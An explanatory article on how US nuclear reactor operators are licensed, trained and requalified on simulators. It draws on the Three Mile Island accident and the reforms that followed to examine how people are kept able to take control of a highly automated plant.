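# Nuclear operator licensing and simulator requalification as a way of keeping humans able to take control

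## What reactor operators do, and what the plant does by itself

A nuclear reactor operator works the controls of a reactor from its control room. At the power reactors now running in the United States, each operator needs a personal licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that also licenses the reactors. Candidates must pass a written examination and an operating test. To keep the licence, they must complete requalification, which is recurring training and testing, much of it on a simulator that copies their own plant's control room.

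Automatic equipment holds a running reactor steady, shuts it down within seconds if measurements go outside set limits, and starts the emergency pumps. The licensing system therefore keeps several thousand people in practice for work that machines do most of the time. It is a long-running attempt to keep people able to take control of something that normally controls itself, which is of wider interest now that AI systems are taking over tasks in other industries.

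### Making heat and getting rid of it

Most power reactors in the United States are pressurised water reactors. An NRC overview with figures from about 2020 lists 63 of them. The other 31 reactors it lists are boiling water reactors, in which the water turns to steam inside the reactor vessel.

A pressurised water reactor has two separate loops of water, as the NRC's *Pressurized Water Reactors* page explains. Fission in the fuel heats the water in the primary loop, which stays liquid because it is under high pressure. Pumps push this water through the tubes of a steam generator. Water in the secondary loop boils around the outside of the tubes, and the steam drives a turbine, condenses, and returns to the steam generator as water. According to the NRC's *Reactor Concepts Manual*, a single primary coolant pump moves about 100,000 gallons a minute and needs a motor of 6,000 to 10,000 horsepower.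 The manual also says that roughly a hundred support systems keep the two loops working.

Control rods regulate the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. Dropping all of them into the core at once stops the reaction. This rapid shutdown is called a scram, or reactor trip.

A scram ends the chain reaction, but the radioactive fragments that fission leaves in the fuel keep decaying and giving off heat. This decay heat falls quickly at first and then very slowly. The table uses a worked example from the American Nuclear Society's *Decay Heat Power in Light Water Reactors* (2005), the standard for this calculation. The figures for one hour and one day are interpolated between times in the standard. The last column applies the percentages to a reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat, roughly what a plant needs to generate 1,000 megawatts of electricity.

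| Time after shutdown | Share of full power | Heat in a 3,000-megawatt reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.1% | 182 megawatts |
| 17 minutes | 2.0% | 59 megawatts |
| 1 hour | about 1.3% | about 40 megawatts |
| 1 day | about 0.6% | about 17 megawatts |
| 12 days | 0.24% | 7 megawatts |
| 4 months | 0.07% | 2 megawatts |

Other sources give rounder, somewhat higher figures. The Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* page, which reproduces a US Department of Energy handbook, lists about 7% immediately after shutdown, falling to 2% within the first hour and 1% within the first day. The exact share depends on the power level at which the reactor was running and for how long.

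Forty megawatts is enough to boil away about 18 kilograms of water every second. If nothing replaces that water, the fuel eventually overheats and fails, so a reactor, unlike many machines, can still be dangerous after it is switched off. Cutting the power to a reactor like this one stops the chain reaction, but it also stops most of the pumps that carry away the remaining heat. The pumps normally run on electricity from the grid. If the grid fails, diesel generators on the site power the emergency pumps.

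According to the NRC manual, the crew removes decay heat in two stages after an ordinary shutdown. First, auxiliary pumps send water from a storage tank to the steam generators, where it boils. The steam goes to the condenser or, if the condenser is unavailable, through relief valves into the open air. This steam comes from the secondary loop, which contains little or no radioactive material. The primary pumps are not essential at this stage, because natural circulation moves enough water through a shut-down core. Later, when the decay heat can no longer produce enough steam and the temperature and pressure have fallen, the crew switches to a system that pumps the reactor's own water through a heat exchanger.

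A broken pipe is harder to handle because the water that should carry the heat away is escaping. The plant has several emergency core cooling systems that inject water at different pressures, from high-pressure pumps for small leaks to low-pressure pumps for large breaks. Each pumped system has two pumps, either of which can supply enough water. The plant also has tanks that need no electricity, because compressed nitrogen pushes their water into the reactor once the pressure there drops far enough.

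### Control systems and the protection system

The plant has two layers of automation. The first, the control systems, holds the plant steady in normal running. One of these systems regulates pressure using the pressuriser, a tank connected to the primary loop and filled partly with water and partly with steam. If the primary water warms up, it expands into the tank, squeezes the steam and raises the pressure. A spray of cooler water then condenses some of the steam, which lowers the pressure again. If that is not enough, relief valves open, followed by safety valves. If the water cools and the pressure falls, electric heaters boil more of the water. All of this happens without any action by the operators. Other control systems regulate the water level in the steam generators and the flow of water into them.

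Control systems can break, or meet a disturbance too large for them to correct. The plant therefore has a protection system, automatic equipment that scrams the reactor when measurements pass set limits and starts emergency cooling if an accident has happened. High pressure in the primary loop is the training example in the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, which covers one manufacturer's design:

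1. Four independent channels measure the pressure, each with its own power supply and its own wiring route.
2. An electronic switch in each channel compares the reading with a limit of 2,385 pounds per square inch, and turns off if the reading reaches it.
3. When any two of the four channels have turned off, logic circuits cut the current that holds the trip breakers closed.
4. The breakers open, the mechanisms holding up the control rods lose power, and the rods fall into the core.

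Under the two-out-of-four rule, a single failed sensor can neither shut down a healthy plant nor prevent a necessary shutdown. The plant also has two complete sets of logic, each with its own breaker, and opening either breaker drops every rod. The rods stay up only while current flows, so a loss of power tends to end in a shutdown.

Engineers also keep the protection system separate from the control systems. The control systems use some of its sensor readings, but the signals pass through one-way amplifiers, so a short circuit in a control cabinet cannot disable the scram.

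All of this deals well with single failures but less well with common-cause failures, in which one fault, such as the same software error in every channel, disables several supposedly separate channels at once. That possibility is one reason regulators still require some manual controls.

The automation also has limits. It can shut the reactor down and start the emergency pumps in seconds, but the table above covers a period of months. Operators have to work out what has gone wrong, choose where to send the heat, watch the water supplies and bring the plant down to a cold condition.

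### The crew and an ordinary shift

The shift crew does that work. Of the two grades of licence, the reactor operator's allows its holder to work the reactor controls, and the senior operator's also allows its holder to direct the people who do. The current rule, *Operators' Licenses* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), defines "controls" narrowly as equipment that directly changes the reactor's power or its reactivity (the tendency of the chain reaction to grow or die away). Much of the plant lies outside that definition, and unlicensed staff open valves and check machinery around the site on instructions from the control room.

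In a typical control room, one reactor operator looks after the reactor and the primary loop, a second looks after the steam and turbine side (the "balance of plant"), and a senior operator supervises both. The NRC applies its minimum staffing rule literally. Its *Information Notice No. 95-23* (1995) describes how both reactor operators left the control room of the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina on November 28, 1994, while the reactor was at power. The senior operator stayed, along with three trainees at the primary, balance-of-plant and senior operator's desks. The rule requires a second licensed person at the controls in addition to the senior operator, so the plant was in breach. One trainee noticed that nobody licensed was supervising him, and the senior operator paged a colleague to come back. The episode lasted about four minutes.

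The NRC set the minimum number of licensed people on every shift in a rule published in July 1983, as part of its response to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The rule suits the plants of that period. In later guidance on staffing exemptions, the NRC said that more automation and new reactor designs would probably change the size of crews and the roles within them.

Crews work around the clock, usually in shifts of 8 or 12 hours, the two lengths that the eCFR uses to count an operator's time on duty. A shift begins with a handover from the outgoing crew. If the plant is running steadily at full power, the crew spends much of the shift reading instruments, answering alarms and keeping track of which equipment is out for repair. The crew also makes small adjustments. Boron dissolved in the primary water absorbs neutrons, as the control rods do, and the crew adds or removes it as conditions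 in the core change.

Testing the protection system also takes time. Technicians do it while the reactor runs, by feeding an artificial signal into one channel and confirming that its switch turns off at the right value. If a technician takes the steps in the wrong order, an alarm alerts the control room. On older plants with relay logic, testing one of the two sets of circuits takes about four hours, compared with about one hour for solid-state logic.

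Starting the plant up is far more hands-on. The steps in the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Manual* include starting the coolant pumps, taking the reactor critical (the point at which the chain reaction sustains itself), starting a main feedwater pump and connecting the generator to the grid. The crew also places the steam generator level control in automatic, so some of the automation that controls the plant at full power is switched on by the operators during startup.

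### The law behind the licence, and how many people hold one

Congress made operator licensing compulsory in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, before the United States had a commercial nuclear power station. Section 107 requires the Commission (then the Atomic Energy Commission, now the NRC) to set uniform conditions for licensing individuals as operators, determine their qualifications, issue licences in the form it prescribes, and suspend them for violations when it considers this desirable.

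The NRC wrote Part 55 of its regulations to comply with section 107, according to the *Final Supporting Statement for 10 CFR Part 55, Operators' Licenses* (2025). Part 55 contains most of the requirements for examinations, simulators and crew size, none of which are in section 107. The duty to have simulator training rules comes from a different statute, the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982. A companion NRC rule bars the plant's owner from letting anyone except licensed operators and supervised trainees work the controls. The NRC is therefore required by statute to license operators, but it has a lot of room to tighten or loosen what a licence involves.

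The NRC's *Operator Licensing* page, which the agency last reviewed in June 2025, lists only about 3,600 active licensed operators at power reactors and another 350 at research and test reactors. The NRC counted 94 power reactors in 2025, so each has about 38 operators on average. The number is that high partly because a control room has three or four desks, and staffing one desk day and night all year takes 8,760 hours, more than four full-time jobs even before allowing for holidays and simulator training. An older edition of the page listed about 4,600 operators in July 2015, but that figure may include research reactors, so the real decline is probably smaller than the difference between the two totals.

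### Running, backing up and overriding

Keeping humans "in control" of an automated plant can mean several things, and a plant can have one without the others.

In the everyday sense, controlling the plant means running it. The crew starts the reactor, changes its power and shuts it down, while the control systems do most of the fine adjustment. Operators get practice at this on the job, but they get less when the plant stays at full power for months.

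Operators back up the automation by doing its job when it fails. The protection system should scram the reactor by itself, but the Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* page notes that a scram can be automatic or manual. If the crew sees that the limits have been passed and the control rods are still up, it has to scram the reactor by hand. It also has to start an emergency pump by hand if the pump fails to start automatically. Such failures are rare enough that an operator could go a whole career without meeting a serious one, so operators have to learn to handle them in the simulator rather than through ordinary work.

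Authority to override is different because a person may decide to stop automatic equipment that is working as its designers intended, or to depart from the plant's written limits. Part 53 of the eCFR, the new rules for advanced reactors, permits either a senior operator or a generally licensed reactor operator to approve a departure from licence conditions in an emergency. A generally licensed reactor operator qualifies through the plant's own training programme, without an individual NRC examination.

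Overriding an automatic system may take little manual skill, often no more than turning a switch, but the authority to do so is dangerous without a correct understanding of the state of the plant. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the emergency pumps started automatically, as they should have, but the operators cut back their flow because they wrongly believed the reactor had too much water.

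## Three Mile Island and the failure of the old training

Three Mile Island Unit 2 was a pressurised water reactor on an island in the Susquehanna River, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Babcock & Wilcox had designed it, and the utility Metropolitan Edison had put it into commercial service three months before the accident. Four licensed men were on duty in the early hours of March 28, 1979: the operators Edward Frederick and Craig Faust, their foreman Fred Scheimann, and William Zewe, who supervised both reactors on the site. All four were veterans of the US Navy's nuclear programme.

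President Carter appointed a commission to investigate, chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The commission reconstructed the night from plant records and the operators' testimony, and reported in October 1979. The NRC commissioned a separate inquiry from Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer, who reported in January 1980.

### The accident as the crew saw it

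Shortly before 4 a.m., workers were trying to clear a blockage in the polishers, filters that clean the secondary water on its way back to the steam generators. In *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, 1979), Kemeny called the polishers "an extremely unimportant part of the system". About half a minute after four, the flow through them stopped, and the main feedwater pumps and turbine tripped.

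The primary loop could not get rid of its heat because no fresh water was reaching the steam generators. The water in the loop warmed and expanded, and the pressure rose. Three seconds in, a relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened to let off steam. Five seconds later the reactor scrammed. Up to this point the plant had worked as designed, and the crew had seen a turbine trip followed by a reactor trip, which operators practise often.

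The pressure dropped, and about 13 seconds after the start the control system cut the current to the relief valve. This should have closed the valve, but it stuck open. The valve's indicator lamp on the control panel was wired to the electrical command, so it went out when the current stopped, even though the valve was still open. Metropolitan Edison had added the lamp after an incident at the plant a year earlier, when the valve had opened and the crew had no indication of it. Frederick and Faust took the dark lamp to mean that the valve was closed.

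The steam generators were also getting no water. The emergency feedwater pumps had started automatically, but somebody had left a valve shut in each of the two supply lines. A maintenance tag covered one of the two lamps that would have shown the valves were closed. Faust found the closed valves after eight minutes and opened them. Kemeny's commission judged that the delay made no significant difference to the damage, though the problem distracted the crew at a critical time.

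Two minutes into the accident, the primary pressure had fallen to about 1,600 pounds per square inch, and the protection system started the high-pressure emergency pumps, which delivered about 1,000 gallons a minute. The pressuriser level was already rising and continued to rise. About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, Frederick turned one off and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The crew also drained water from the primary loop faster to bring the level down.

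The loop was losing water through the open valve, but the level in the pressuriser rose because the valve was at the top of the tank. Steam escaping there lowered the pressure in the tank, and water moved into it from the rest of the loop. At the reactor's normal pressure of about 2,155 pounds per square inch, water boils at roughly 645°F. At 1,350 pounds it boils at about 580°F, which was close to the temperature of the water leaving the core. From about five and a half minutes, steam was forming in the primary loop and pushing more water up into the pressuriser, so the tank filled as the rest of the system emptied.

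More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes. Faust told the commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away, because it gave him no useful information. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than two hours behind.

Several clues pointed to the open valve, and the crew had an explanation for each or did not see it:

- The pipe downstream of the valve was at about 285°F, and the emergency procedure gave 200°F as a sign of an open valve. But the valve had been leaking for weeks, so the crew was used to a hot pipe.
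- The tank that collects the valve's discharge overfilled and burst its safety disc at about 4:15. Its gauges were on a panel out of sight of the main console.
- Water was collecting in the bottom of the containment building, the reinforced structure around the reactor, and an alarm reported this at 4:11. The crew did not connect it with the relief valve.

By about five o'clock the four main coolant pumps were shaking because they were pumping a mixture of steam and water. The crew shut down two of them at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41, fearing that the vibration would wreck them. The operators expected natural circulation to take over, as it does in an ordinary shutdown, but steam had collected at the high points of the loop and blocked the flow. The water level in the reactor vessel dropped below the top of the fuel.

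At 6:22 a.m., the crew stopped the leak by closing the block valve, a second valve in the same line. The leak had lasted two hours and 22 minutes and drained roughly a third of the primary water. The idea of closing the valve came from someone who had not been in the room when the lamp went out. Frederick testified that it was a supervisor arriving for the next shift, while others traced the idea to a question that a Babcock & Wilcox engineer had asked over the telephone.

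Closing the valve did not end the accident, because the crew still did not restore the full flow of emergency water and keep it on. According to Physics Today, the operators took over four hours to realise that cutting the flow had been a mistake. About half the core melted. Nobody knew this until the mid-1980s, when cameras and clean-up crews reached the inside of the vessel. The vessel held, and Kemeny's commission found that radiation doses to people nearby had been very small.

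### What the crew had learned

The crew's decision to cut back the emergency pumps followed directly from their training, though it looks reckless in hindsight. Operators had no gauge for the amount of water in the reactor vessel, so they judged it from the level in the pressuriser. They assumed that if the pressuriser had enough water, the primary loop did too. Kemeny described the rule this way in the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine account. It holds as long as the only steam in the loop is in the pressuriser.

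Their instructors had also taught them to avoid "going solid", which means filling the pressuriser completely with water. Steam in the tank normally cushions changes in pressure. Liquid water hardly compresses, so without the steam a small change in temperature or flow can raise the pressure sharply and damage valves or pipes. The plant's written procedures prohibited a solid pressuriser except during pressure tests. The emergency procedure for a leak listed falling pressure and a falling pressuriser level as signs. The crew saw falling pressure but a rising level, which did not match the leak procedure and looked like the start of going solid.

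Physics Today concluded that the level gauge was probably correct, despite early speculation that it must have been wrong. The operators drew the wrong conclusion from its reading. The magazine argued that they should have recognised from the falling pressure and steady coolant temperature that they were losing coolant. That criticism is fair as physics, but recognising the pattern required the crew to compare pressure with temperature and work out whether the water was close to boiling, and their training had given them little practice at that.

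Metropolitan Edison's operators spent about a week a year on a simulator that Babcock & Wilcox ran in Lynchburg, Virginia, which was modelled on another plant's control room. The commission's staff report on the selection, training, qualification and licensing of the Three Mile Island operators (1979) found that the simulator could not show the pressuriser level rising while the primary pressure fell. Simulators of that generation generally could not model boiling in the primary loop outside the pressuriser. Repeated training there would have made an operator more confident in the wrong rule, because in every exercise the pressuriser level was a good guide to the amount of water.

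The staff report also examined the licensing exam. A candidate needed an average of 70% over the whole written paper, and could pass despite failing the section on emergency procedures. The paper had no separate section on thermodynamics. The NRC set no minimum level of schooling for operators and no qualifications for their instructors, and it left most of the training content to the utilities. Metropolitan Edison's programme complied with the rules. The four men on duty had scored above the national average in their exams, so it is hard to argue that the system had licensed an unusually weak crew.

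Standards also differed between companies. The NRC's *Task IA2 Operating Personnel Training and Qualifications* later used the judgement of a panel from the Pacific Northwest Laboratory to estimate what better training would achieve. The panel judged that only about 15% of reactor licensees already had a good programme and good operators, and so had little to gain. This figure is an expert guess, not based on measured error rates, but it suggests that the weaknesses went well beyond one utility.

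### The warning from Davis-Besse

A crew at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, also a Babcock & Wilcox design, had already made the same mistake on September 24, 1977. The plant lost feedwater and its relief valve stuck open. The pressure fell, the pressuriser level rose, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically. After about 20 minutes they worked out that the valve was open and closed the block valve. The reactor had been running at only 9% power and had little decay heat, so the fuel was not damaged.

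Joseph Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, wrote a memorandum in November 1977 proposing that the company tell its customers when it was safe to stop the emergency pumps. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, wrote a stronger one. Dunn warned that if the reactor had been at full power, the core could well have been uncovered and the fuel damaged. He recommended that operators leave the pumps running until they had checked that the water was safely below its boiling point.

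The instruction never went out. In August 1978, the department that would have sent it asked whether keeping the pumps on might cause the primary loop to go solid, and the question was still unresolved on the day of the accident. Frederick cut back the flow because of the same concern, and the letter it had held up might have stopped him.

The NRC had its own warnings. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had written an analysis showing that the pressuriser level could mislead operators during a small leak. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, had pressed his concerns about Davis-Besse on colleagues for months before taking them to two commissioners on March 22, 1979, six days before the accident.

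Davis-Besse is the best evidence on the question of blame. Two crews at different utilities, 18 months apart, saw the same combination of readings and turned off the same kind of pumps. Shared training and procedures explain this much more easily than individual lapses do.

### The dispute over blame

Many people at the time nevertheless blamed the operators. GAO's *NRC's Operator Licensing Program* (1979), which Congress's auditors issued seven weeks after the accident, notes that the NRC's chairman and its director of reactor regulation had both publicly named human error as a major factor. That August, the NRC's inspection office similarly concluded that the core would probably have survived if the crew had let the emergency pumps work as intended. Babcock & Wilcox made the same argument in court after the plant's owners sued it, and the two sides settled in 1983.

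This is correct as a statement about cause, and the later inquiries did not dispute it. Kemeny's commission called inappropriate operator action the major factor that turned a minor incident into a serious accident. But it also examined why the operators had acted as they did, and pointed to their training, their procedures, the control room and the failure of several organisations to learn from earlier events. Rogovin put still more weight on organisations, concluding that the main weaknesses in reactor safety were in management rather than hardware.

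Rogovin's inquiry had hired a human-factors firm, the Essex Corporation, to study the control room. Thomas Malone and colleagues wrote up the work as *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance at Three Mile Island-2* (NUREG/CR-1270, 1980). They went further than Kemeny in clearing the crew. They attributed the errors to the design of the equipment, the way it presented information, the emergency procedures and the training, not to any deficiency in the operators. A 1979 NRC paper on human factors quotes Essex's remark that nuclear plant procedures "have not progressed out of the stone age".

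The control room was badly designed. After an incident in April 1978, Frederick, one of its operators, had written to the plant's management that the alarm system was so poorly designed that it was little help in analysing an emergency. But the design does not fully explain the accident. The pressure gauge was correct and in plain view, and the shift supervisor who came in that morning looked at the same panels and suspected the valve. A better lamp would probably have prevented this accident, but operators would still not have learned from it that a pressuriser can be full while the reactor is emptying.

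Charles Perrow, a sociologist who had written a paper for Kemeny's commission, thought all these explanations missed the point. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some technologies, because they combine two properties, will produce serious accidents however good their operators and managers are.

Interactive complexity means that parts of the system affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot see directly, so small failures can combine into something the operators cannot make sense of. Tight coupling means that processes follow one another quickly, with little slack and no way to pause to think. Within about 13 seconds at Three Mile Island, the feedwater had failed, closed valves had blocked the backup supply, the relief valve had stuck and the lamp had misled the crew. Each fault was trivial by itself. Perrow called the result a "normal" accident, meaning a rare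 but expected product of the system's structure.

In Perrow's view, adding safety equipment does not solve the problem, because each new device is another part that can interact with the rest. He also argued that complexity requires operators who are free to investigate and improvise, while tight coupling requires strict, centralised drill, and that one organisation cannot easily provide both. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power.

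Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, replied in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001) that the accident does not fit the theory built on it. The combination was not a surprise, since it had already occurred at Davis-Besse and people had written memoranda about it. Hopkins therefore blamed ordinary management failures that better organisations avoid. Researchers on "high-reliability organisations", such as Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, had studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They argued that constant training, redundancy and a habit of reporting errors can keep complex, fast-moving systems safe for long periods.

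Perrow's defenders answer that large organisations receive many warnings and can usually tell which ones mattered only after an accident. Scott Sagan tested the two schools against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He found enough near-misses and concealed errors to side mostly with Perrow.

Hopkins has the stronger argument about Three Mile Island itself. The Davis-Besse crew worked out what was wrong in 20 minutes, so people could understand the situation, and Dunn's proposed instruction was short and would probably have saved the core. No single accident could refute Perrow's general claim that some other unforeseen combination will eventually turn up. Kemeny's commission came close to combining the two positions. It was convinced that an accident like this one was eventually inevitable, but only because of the deficiencies it had found,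 which people could correct.

GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980) compared eight investigations of the accident and found that most attributed it to a combination of equipment failures, poor training, poor design and inadequate procedures. It added that the NRC had known about many of these deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important.

### Overriding equipment that was working

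Whoever deserves the blame, the accident complicates the case for keeping humans in control of automated systems. The emergency pumps would have kept the core covered if the crew had not intervened. The protection system started the pumps on low pressure, a crude rule that ignored the pressuriser level. The operators had more information than that rule used, but they made a worse decision.

Other events that night count against locking the operators out of the controls. The pumps that drain the containment building had also started automatically, and they were sending water from the leak into another building that was not designed to contain it. An operator noticed, and the crew correctly turned them off at 4:38. Physics Today reports that the containment building did not seal itself automatically for nearly four hours, because the isolation system activated only at high pressure inside the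 building. The leak stopped because a person closed the block valve, which no automatic system would have done.

The NRC restricted operators' authority to override the automatic safety systems but did not abolish it. On April 5, eight days after the accident, it instructed plants of the same design that operators should not override these systems unless leaving them on would make the plant unsafe. In most cases, operators could turn off the emergency pumps only if the pumps had run for at least 20 minutes and the primary water was at least 50°F below its boiling point. Dunn had asked for essentially the same thing 14 months earlier. Operators now had to base the decision on a measurement that would have led them to the right choice on March 28.

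### The reforms

In May 1979 the NRC set up a team of engineers and scientists to decide what else to change. According to NRC's *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Final Report*, the team had issued short-term recommendations for operating plants and pending licence applications by July. Outside specialists worked on the rest. One independent review for the NRC covered the selection and training of operators, ways to keep them competent and motivated, and the qualifications of the agency's own examiners. The main changes, some of which took most of a decade, were these:

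- The NRC added heat transfer, fluid flow and thermodynamics to the written examination.
- It raised the pass mark from 70% overall to 80% overall, with at least 70% in every section.
- It made simulators part of the operating test, and in 1987 it required each plant to have the use of one that matched its own control room.
- Each shift gained a technical adviser with an engineering or science background, whose job was to stand back and diagnose.
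- The 1983 staffing rule fixed the minimum number of licensed people on shift.
- Plants installed indicators that show the actual position of the relief valves.
- Plants installed meters that show how far the primary water is from boiling, and later instruments for detecting a low water level in the reactor vessel.
- Utilities had to review their control rooms for design faults, for which Mallory, Fleger and colleagues (1980), in *Human Engineering Guide to Control Room Evaluation*, supplied a method.
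- Utilities rewrote their emergency instructions as symptom-based procedures, which a crew can follow without first knowing what has broken.
- Plants changed their containment controls so that more than one kind of signal would seal the building.
- The NRC opened an office to analyse incidents across all plants, and made Michelson its first director.
- The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979 to inspect plants and share lessons between them, and it later began to accredit their training programmes.

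## How a person becomes a licensed operator

The four men on duty when the Three Mile Island accident began had all passed the federal examination of their day. Today's examination is harder. Candidates usually work at a power plant for at least 18 months, then train for 18 to 24 months before taking it. The plant's owner still picks the candidates, trains them and drafts most of the examinations. The NRC approves each examination, runs the operating test and decides who gets a licence.

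### Getting into the class

A typical candidate has a high school diploma and already works at the plant as a non-licensed operator. According to the NRC's summary of the entry requirements, this person needs about 18 months of power plant experience, including six months in that job after qualifying on the plant's safety systems. A Navy reactor operator needs 18 months in that role, and someone from a coal or gas station needs 27 months.

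Many senior operators start as operators and move up after a year or more of active duty at the same site. However, a graduate in engineering or a related science can train directly as a senior operator after 18 months of responsible work at a similar nuclear plant, so the person supervising the control room may never have held an operator's licence. Utilities decide which sciences count as related. The NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Effectiveness Review* (2024) counted 15 applicants, out of 883 in two years, who qualified with a "related science" degree. Their subjects included nursing and automotive technology. All 15 passed, but the group is too small to prove much.

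The Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* (1987) requires a candidate's employer to ask the NRC to examine the candidate, and to certify that the candidate has finished the training and that the plant needs another operator. Candidates do not have to be US citizens.

A doctor must examine each candidate before licensing and every two years afterwards. The doctor checks whether the person's health could impair their work or cause errors that endanger the public. If a candidate falls short of the medical standard, the NRC can still issue a licence with conditions. It usually sends such cases to its own medical expert, but not when the only condition is wearing glasses or a hearing aid, or using a breathing machine for sleep apnoea. A candidate may sit the licensing examination during the medical review, but gets no licence until the review ends.

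### Working out what to teach

The NRC now requires a "systems approach to training", which means that the plant derives its lessons from an analysis of the job. The NRC's *Training Review Criteria and Procedures*, a draft guide published in July 2026, sets out the method in detail. For an operator it works roughly like this:

1. Working operators, supervisors and instructors break the job into duties and the duties into tasks. For the person at the reactor controls, one duty is the rod control system, and two of its tasks are latching the rods and withdrawing them.
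2. They rate each task from 1 to 5 for difficulty, importance and frequency, and use the ratings to decide which tasks need formal training and which need refresher training as well.
3. For each task they choose, they write down the starting conditions, the essential steps, the standard for success and the knowledge it takes. They also list what can go wrong, such as a discharge valve that stays shut after the operator starts a pump.
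4. Instructors turn this into learning objectives, lessons and tests. An objective might be to move the control rods to change the core temperature, given an abnormal temperature reading.
5. After training, the plant checks how people perform in the job and revises the course.

The frequency rating, which matters most for emergencies, runs from 1 for a task that comes up less than once a year to 5 for one that comes up more than once a week. An emergency action would get the lowest frequency score and perhaps the highest importance score, so operators are unlikely to stay good at it through ordinary work.

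Automation makes task analysis harder. A task is usually defined as something an observer can watch, with a beginning, an end and a few steps in between. In a highly automated plant, a list of such tasks is short and omits much of what the operator has to understand. The NRC therefore suggests adding tasks such as monitoring an automatic system, interpreting its output or running it manually. It also advises designers of new plants not to borrow task lists from older plants.

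The weakness of this method is that a plant will not train people for a task that nobody put on the list. A job analysis done in 1978 could easily have left out the task of recognising that water was boiling in the primary loop, because most specialists of the time overlooked it too. Step 5 is supposed to guard against such omissions, together with a rule of good practice that events at other plants should prompt a new analysis. The Davis-Besse incident would have been a reason for one if somebody had circulated an account of it.

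### Two years of training

The course combines classroom teaching, simulator sessions and supervised work in the plant. It covers reactor theory, thermodynamics, the plant's systems and how they interact, and emergency response.

Each new candidate must also carry out at least five "significant control manipulations", actions that change the reactor's power or reactivity. Under the NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (NUREG-1021), an action counts only if its effect is large enough for the operator to see clearly. On a simulator, a power change must be at least 10%. Supervising someone else's manipulation does not count. All five can take place on the simulator if it models the real plant's current fuel load, so a newly licensed operator may never have changed the power of an actual reactor.

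That makes time spent in the real control room more important. Until 2022, NUREG-1021 called for trainees to spend three months as an extra person on shift with a licensed crew. The current version lets each plant set the period. In 52 examinations between January 2023 and June 2024, the NRC found one plant that had shortened it, to six weeks or at least 240 hours. The plant had based the new period on how long trainees took to complete their practical tasks. NRC staff said they could not tell, without more documents, whether a proper job analysis supported the change.

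### The industry's own accrediting board

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a private industry body, runs the National Nuclear Accrediting Board, which reviews and accredits each plant's operator training programmes. By 2001, according to the NRC's *Eligibility of Operator License Applicants*, every plant had voluntarily obtained accreditation and periodically renewed it.

Plants have a practical reason to volunteer for accreditation, because the NRC treats an accredited programme as one it has approved itself. The plant then only has to certify that a candidate completed the course, without describing each part of it. This gives the industry a good deal of authority, since the industry's training academy writes the education and experience guidelines and NRC examiners cannot waive those requirements for a candidate in an accredited programme. A candidate can, however, take the examination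 first and finish up to six months of the required experience afterwards. The NRC deferred to these guidelines when it dropped its own three-month rule for time on shift.

This arrangement is defensible because the institute's staff know the plants well, and managers may listen to criticism from their peers more readily than from an inspector. But the utilities pay for the institute, and it does not publish its evaluations of individual plants, so outsiders can do little to check its judgement. The NRC monitors the board and reviews changes to the guidelines. Its strongest independent check is the examination, which every candidate must pass regardless of the programme's reputation.

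### The written paper

An operator answers 75 multiple-choice questions, and a senior operator answers those plus 25 more. The NRC's *Examination Schedule and Results* page lists a pass mark of 80% overall for both, with senior operators also needing at least 70% on the additional questions. An operator therefore needs 60 correct answers, and a senior operator needs 80, including at least 18 of the additional 25.

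The questions for operators sample 14 subjects fixed by regulation, from reactor physics and core design to emergency procedures and radiation monitoring. These subjects cover the "automatic and manual features" of the control and safety systems. The questions for senior operators add seven subjects that concern judgement and authority more, such as the reasons behind the plant's operating limits, and how to assess the plant's condition and choose the right procedure.

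The written exam for operators no longer has the minimum score for each section that the NRC introduced after Three Mile Island. Until September 2021, candidates also took a separate national fundamentals test on reactor theory, thermodynamics and components. The NRC has since moved that material into the plant's own operator exam, which must include at least six questions on theory. A candidate can get 15 questions wrong and still pass, so in principle they could miss all six. This weakness is milder than the one before the accident, when a candidate could pass despite failing the section on emergency procedures.

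The change led to a formal dissent inside the NRC, which agreed to track the results. In the first 18 months, 625 applicants averaged 87.5% on the fundamentals questions, but about one in nine scored below 70%. Those who had taken the old national test averaged 88%, compared with 86% for those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance. It is too early to be reassured, because nearly three-quarters of the applicants had taken the old test and the rest probably came from courses built to prepare people for it. The NRC plans to keep collecting data until September 2027.

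### The operating test

The operating test has two parts, a walk-through and a series of simulator scenarios. NRC examiners give all of it.

In the walk-through, the candidate performs tasks one at a time. The examiner describes the starting conditions and asks for a result, such as putting a particular pump into service. Some tasks take place in the control room or on the simulator, and some in the plant, where the candidate shows and explains each action without touching the equipment. Others are administrative. In some tasks, the normal method fails partway through, and the candidate has to notice and find another way. A worked example in NUREG-1021 has 15 tasks in the walk-through and 33 separate events in the scenarios.

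For the scenarios, the candidates work as a crew to handle faults on the simulator, but the examiners grade each person individually. According to the NRC, a test usually has three to five scenarios, each with at least two critical tasks, which are steps the crew must get right because failing them would endanger the plant. Examiners and plant staff agree beforehand on what counts as failure, which can be difficult to define. NUREG-1021 gives the example of a task that requires starting a pump if the pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch. An operator who waited until the pressure reached zero would still meet that standard, so the examiners need a lower limit, or some other point at which the action comes too late.

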